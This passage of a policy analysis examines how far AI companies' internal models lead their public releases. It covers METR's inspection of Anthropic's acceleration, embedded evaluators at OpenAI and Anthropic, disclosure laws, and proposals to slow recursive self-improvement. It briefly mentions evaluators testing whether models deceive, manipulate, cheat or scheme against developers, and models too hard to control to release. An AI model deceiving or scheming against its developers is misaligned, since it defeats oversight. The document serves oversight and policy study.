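Outsiders would notice such a change late. Suppose a company with a three-month lag doubled its rate of progress three months ago, from 15.5 to 31 index points a year. Its newest public model dates from just before the change, so the public record shows nothing unusual, but the hidden gap on release day has already grown from 3.9 points to 7.8. If the companies have recently sped up, any estimate of today's gap that uses the public rate of progress, including the one below, will be too low.

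### Why open-weight models are further behind than they look

Published comparisons of open-weight and closed models use public release dates. Epoch AI's average gap of four months since January 2026 is therefore the gap between open-weight models and the best publicly available closed models. The gap to the best internal models is longer by the closed companies' internal lag. If progress is steady and that lag is three months, the four-month gap becomes seven months, and the average gap of 8 index points becomes about 12.

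Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to pass that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. If Google finished Gemini 3 Pro two months before releasing it, which is only an assumption, then a private model reached Kimi K2.6's level seven months before the public could download one that did. Moonshot must also have finished its model before releasing it. A comparison of how quickly the two companies develop models should therefore subtract Moonshot's delay between finishing and release, but a measure of how far a downloadable model trails the internal frontier should not.

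Epoch AI can do little about this. Its data list a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no index score.

Open-weight developers also depend on the leaders' releases, because many of them train their models partly on outputs from closed ones. Buck sees this as a sign that their methods lag further behind than their scores do. If the leading companies withheld their best models, open-weight developers would lose that source of training data.

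### A range for early December 2026

The evidence supports a wide range of estimates for the gap between the internal frontier and the best public models on 5 December 2026. The table converts months into index points at 15.5 points a year.

| Case | Assumption | Months of progress | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | GPT-6.2 Astra was as capable as any internal model when OpenAI finished it, a month before release | 1.6 | 2 |
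| Middle | The best public models now equal what OpenAI had privately on 1 September | 3.1 | 4 |
| High | The internal model led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in early September; internal progress has since added 4 points and public releases 3 | 7 | 9 |

The low case, a lead of two points, is hard to reconcile with the testimony. Two points is less than the usual error in a single score, and few researchers would call a model with that lead far more powerful. If no public model has yet matched the one that solved Navier–Stokes, the middle case is a minimum, because the internal frontier must have passed today's public level before September. A gap of three to seven months is therefore more likely than a gap of two. Buck's figure of 2.5 months is near the bottom of the full range, though it measures something else.

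The high estimate is based on a lead in mathematics, where the companies have shown the most results and probably improved the fastest. For work that is harder to check, the gap could easily be closer to three months than seven.

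## What outside inspectors can see and companies must disclose

AI companies have let a few outsiders use unreleased models, read internal scores and question staff. But the companies also control much of what these outsiders can publish, so the public may not learn what the inspectors find.

### METR's access to four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared private information about the models' capabilities and trends in the pace of progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the exercise was designed to be repeated periodically instead of being tied to public releases. Inspections that happen only at release would miss progress in models that companies keep internal.

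METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, so at least one outside group knew about the model when Opus 4.6 was still the best Anthropic model known to the public.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of its private facts METR could publish. No company could veto the public report as a whole, but any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, it also tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities, such as which one had the strongest unreleased model and by how many months.

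### How fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving

In August METR began a longer investigation at Anthropic, this time into whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's own evidence on this question, in the research section of the company's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

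METR's new investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. METR had been able to use the companies' best models in the spring, but in this investigation it studied one company's records in much more depth.

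METR dated the unreleased model on its chart by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. METR then compared the slope of Anthropic's version of the capabilities index before and after October 2025. In the main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after that date as they had from March 2024 until then, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

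Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's released models are consistent with the Mythos Preview jump being a one-time step, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models supported this reading but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If Mowshowitz is right, release timing made a lasting acceleration look like a one-time jump.

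However, some of that increase may come from how the models were dated. Brinsa's account implies that released models were plotted at their public release dates and unreleased ones at the earlier date when staff got access. Staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. If the unreleased models were plotted six weeks early relative to the released ones, they would sit 1.8 points above the trend even if Anthropic's pace had stayed at 15.7 points a year. Over a 12-month period, moving the last point six weeks later would lower a ratio of 1.9 to about 1.7, the same as the estimate without the unreleased models. The published chart is therefore weaker evidence against the one-off jump than Mowshowitz suggests, although METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish.

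METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest of these factors. This timing is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview without much help from AI.

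In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

Suppose half of normal progress comes from more training computation and half from better methods. If progress from computation continues at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each, so tripling it without extra computing power takes nine times as much work (3²), the top of Cotra's range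 of four to nine. Because each further improvement is harder to find, sustaining the faster pace might now take about ten times as much. The calculation shows that the two figures are compatible but doesn't confirm either.

The private evidence also changed the meaning of Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the report's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

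Outsiders still can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

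If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lag at Anthropic hides about 7.5 index points. METR's lowest and highest estimates would put the figure at 4.3 and 11.4 points.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

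Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. That could nearly close the knowledge gap between the company and its inspectors without telling the public anything more, because the information Anthropic says it won't share includes details about computing and training. Those details are relevant to predicting how good its next model will be and when it will arrive.

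OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal, because a report on an unreleased model that appears only after the model's launch adds to the history of the internal frontier but doesn't reveal the current gap between internal and released models.

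OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, sent six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team would examine models during training, testing and internal deployment. Both teams will probably learn when particular models were ready, but their task is to study how models behave, not how quickly they improve.

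In September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators would get access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes it but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

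The public heard about this disagreement because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because an evaluator who reports finding nothing, without saying how little it could examine, may leave people worse informed than before.

Companies can also publish internal data themselves. Mowshowitz notes that later in November OpenAI released figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so dated figures can show steady improvement that benchmarks miss.

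### What the law requires

Embedded evaluation is voluntary. Companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the pledge is not law. The main legal duties come from California and the European Union.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

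These summaries cover risk, and the law doesn't require them to include a model's completion date, its benchmark scores or its lead over public models. The office can't release the summaries under California's public records law. They may also come too late, because a company on a quarterly schedule could start using a model like Mythos Preview and announce it publicly between two summaries.

SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to others. The report must include the release date, which is the only date outsiders already know.

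A lesser-known California law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring the missing dates. Since January 2026, developers of publicly available generative AI have had to publish a summary of their training data, including the period in which they collected the data and the dates they first used each dataset in development. A precise answer would show roughly when work on a model started, but not when it finished. The duty also applies only once the public can use the system.

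The EU's AI Act gives officials more information, and sometimes gives it to them earlier. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ calculations in training, or after the company knows that it will. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model months before release. Developers must also document the computation and time used in training, and the Commission's AI Office can request these records. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public sees little of this information.

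Whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally is disputed. The argument that it does not relies on two passages. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that the obligations for a model should not apply when a company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

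The same recital can also be read to support coverage. A model that writes a chatbot's code or produces its training data is arguably essential to a service for others. A company's use of a model for its daily work is also hard to describe as mere testing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. On that view, a better version of a model already on sale in Europe would fall under the Act even if only staff could use it.

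A new pretrained model that no customer uses is harder to bring within the Act, especially if the company uses it for research. Such a model could also create the largest hidden gap. The argument from the guidelines is stronger for improved versions of released models, whose progress is usually easier to anticipate.

Securities law has unexpectedly become a source of information about AI companies' internal progress, because a company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the important risks to its business. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Investors learned something from this about the pace inside the company, but the statement included no model, date or score.

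| Rule | Completion date | Scores of unreleased models | Size of the gap | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal-risk summaries | Not required | Not required | Not required | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, reports on new models | Not required | Not required | Not required | The public, at release |
| AB 2013 | Not required, but gives dates of first data use | Not required | Not required | The public, at release |
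| EU AI Act | Officials may be able to infer it | Officials may be able to request them | Officials could estimate it if the Act applies | European Commission |
| US securities law | Only if important to investors | Only if important to investors | Only if important to investors | The public |

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and won't fill these gaps. The public could not use any of these laws to learn all three facts about a model still in private use.

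### Publishing regular figures on internal models

The most direct remedy would be for each company to publish the score and completion date of its best internal model every three months. In the earlier example of a company with a three-month lag and a release every six months, the gap between its best internal model and what the public knows averages 7.8 points. With quarterly reports, that gap would grow from zero to 3.9 points between updates and average 1.9.

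Such figures would also let outsiders tell whether an apparent jump came from release timing or a sudden advance. If a company reported scores of 160, 164 and 168 before releasing a model that scored 168, outsiders would have seen the eight-point gain over its last release build up gradually. If the reported scores were 160, 160 and 168, the jump would have been real inside the company as well. Customers still couldn't use the unreleased models, so the steps in what they can do would stay the same size.

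Existing proposals don't go quite this far. METR proposes working with developers to analyse how much AI automation is speeding up their internal capability growth, and sharing the evidence with the public. In a note summarised by PulseAugur, METR suggests giving the most sensitive information only to governments, selected researchers or trusted intermediaries.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Each assessment would create a dated record of the model, but the outline calls for publishing serious incidents, not scores.

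Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence itself should be public, because the science is too immature for an auditor simply to certify that a company is safe. The same reasoning applies to measuring progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and other researchers could have tried their own methods with access to the data.

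Companies would object that this gives away trade secrets. A score and a date reveal much less than a training method, but competitors can still infer from a sudden rise that a new approach has worked, and they may race to find it. Thieves could also learn whose computers hold the most valuable model. These are reasonable arguments for a short delay, though OpenAI has already advertised a very strong unreleased model by announcing the model's mathematical proofs. A one-month delay would raise the average gap under quarterly reporting from 1.9 to 3.2 points, still less than half of today's gap.

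Disclosure rules may also discourage developers from looking for risks, according to METR's note. A company that has to publish its test results could postpone the tests. A useful rule would therefore set dates for both testing and publication.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei suggests that the law set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow.

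Neither version requires a company to release anything, so the internal lag could stay unchanged. The wait would shrink the visible steps only by slowing progress. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. Suppose AI's contribution to Anthropic's research grew evenly over a year from nothing to 0.8 of the old pace, which is 80% of a doubling. Using tools that are 14 days older would then reduce the research pace by 0.8 × 14/365, or 0.03 of the old pace. Since the company now works at about twice the old pace, it would slow down by 1.5%. A 90-day wait would slow it by 10%. A six-month step of about 16 index points would shrink by 0.2 points with the 14-day wait and 1.6 points with the 90-day wait, and both changes would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

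The effect would grow if AI took over more of the research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if there were six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

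A company that waits alone also risks losing ground to its rivals. Amodei made this point about another measure, delaying the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. He argued that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A law would hold those companies to the same limit, but not their Chinese competitors.

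The wait could still improve public knowledge indirectly, because a regulator enforcing it would have to record when each model is finished. The regulator would first have to define "finished", since Anthropic's 14-day period begins "after training" but its staff used Mythos Preview while training continued. If the regulator published the dates, outsiders could measure internal lag directly for the first time.

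### Requiring public release during the wait

Patel would amend Amodei's plan so that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. Patel expects the gap to widen without this rule, and hopes the rule would alert governments to new capabilities and expose alignment problems while there was still time to fix them.

Of the three proposals, this one would change the visible steps most. The waiting period would start at release, so each week of internal lag would delay the model's use in research by a week. Companies would also have a strong reason to release small improvements often instead of saving them up. Suppose a company releases each model one month after finishing it. The newest model it could use for research would be between four and ten months old if it released models every six months, but between four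 and five months old if it released them monthly.

The change would probably begin with a large jump. Companies that had been holding back strong models would release them to start the clock, and the public record would catch up with months of past progress at once. If the internal lead were three to seven months, the jump would be roughly four to nine points. Observers who did not know about the rule might take it for a breakthrough.

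An earlier public release of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview might have helped criminals. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards. Companies could also make public versions refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them for it. Patel also argues that a company that can't control a model well enough to release it publicly shouldn't trust it to build the next one.

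That last argument is persuasive when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, but less so when it comes from users. A company can vet and monitor its staff far more easily than it can millions of customers, so a model could be reasonably safe to use internally but unsafe to release. The rule would also pressure companies to cut safety work short, because each week spent on safeguards would delay their research. An independent check before release would reduce that pressure but lengthen the lag.

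Companies might also comply with the rule by releasing a much weaker version. Patel treats releasing Fable, the version with extra safeguards, as enough to permit the use of Mythos in research. If safeguards or refusals lowered Fable's scores, a gap would remain between the public and internal versions. A regulator would need both versions' scores to measure that gap.
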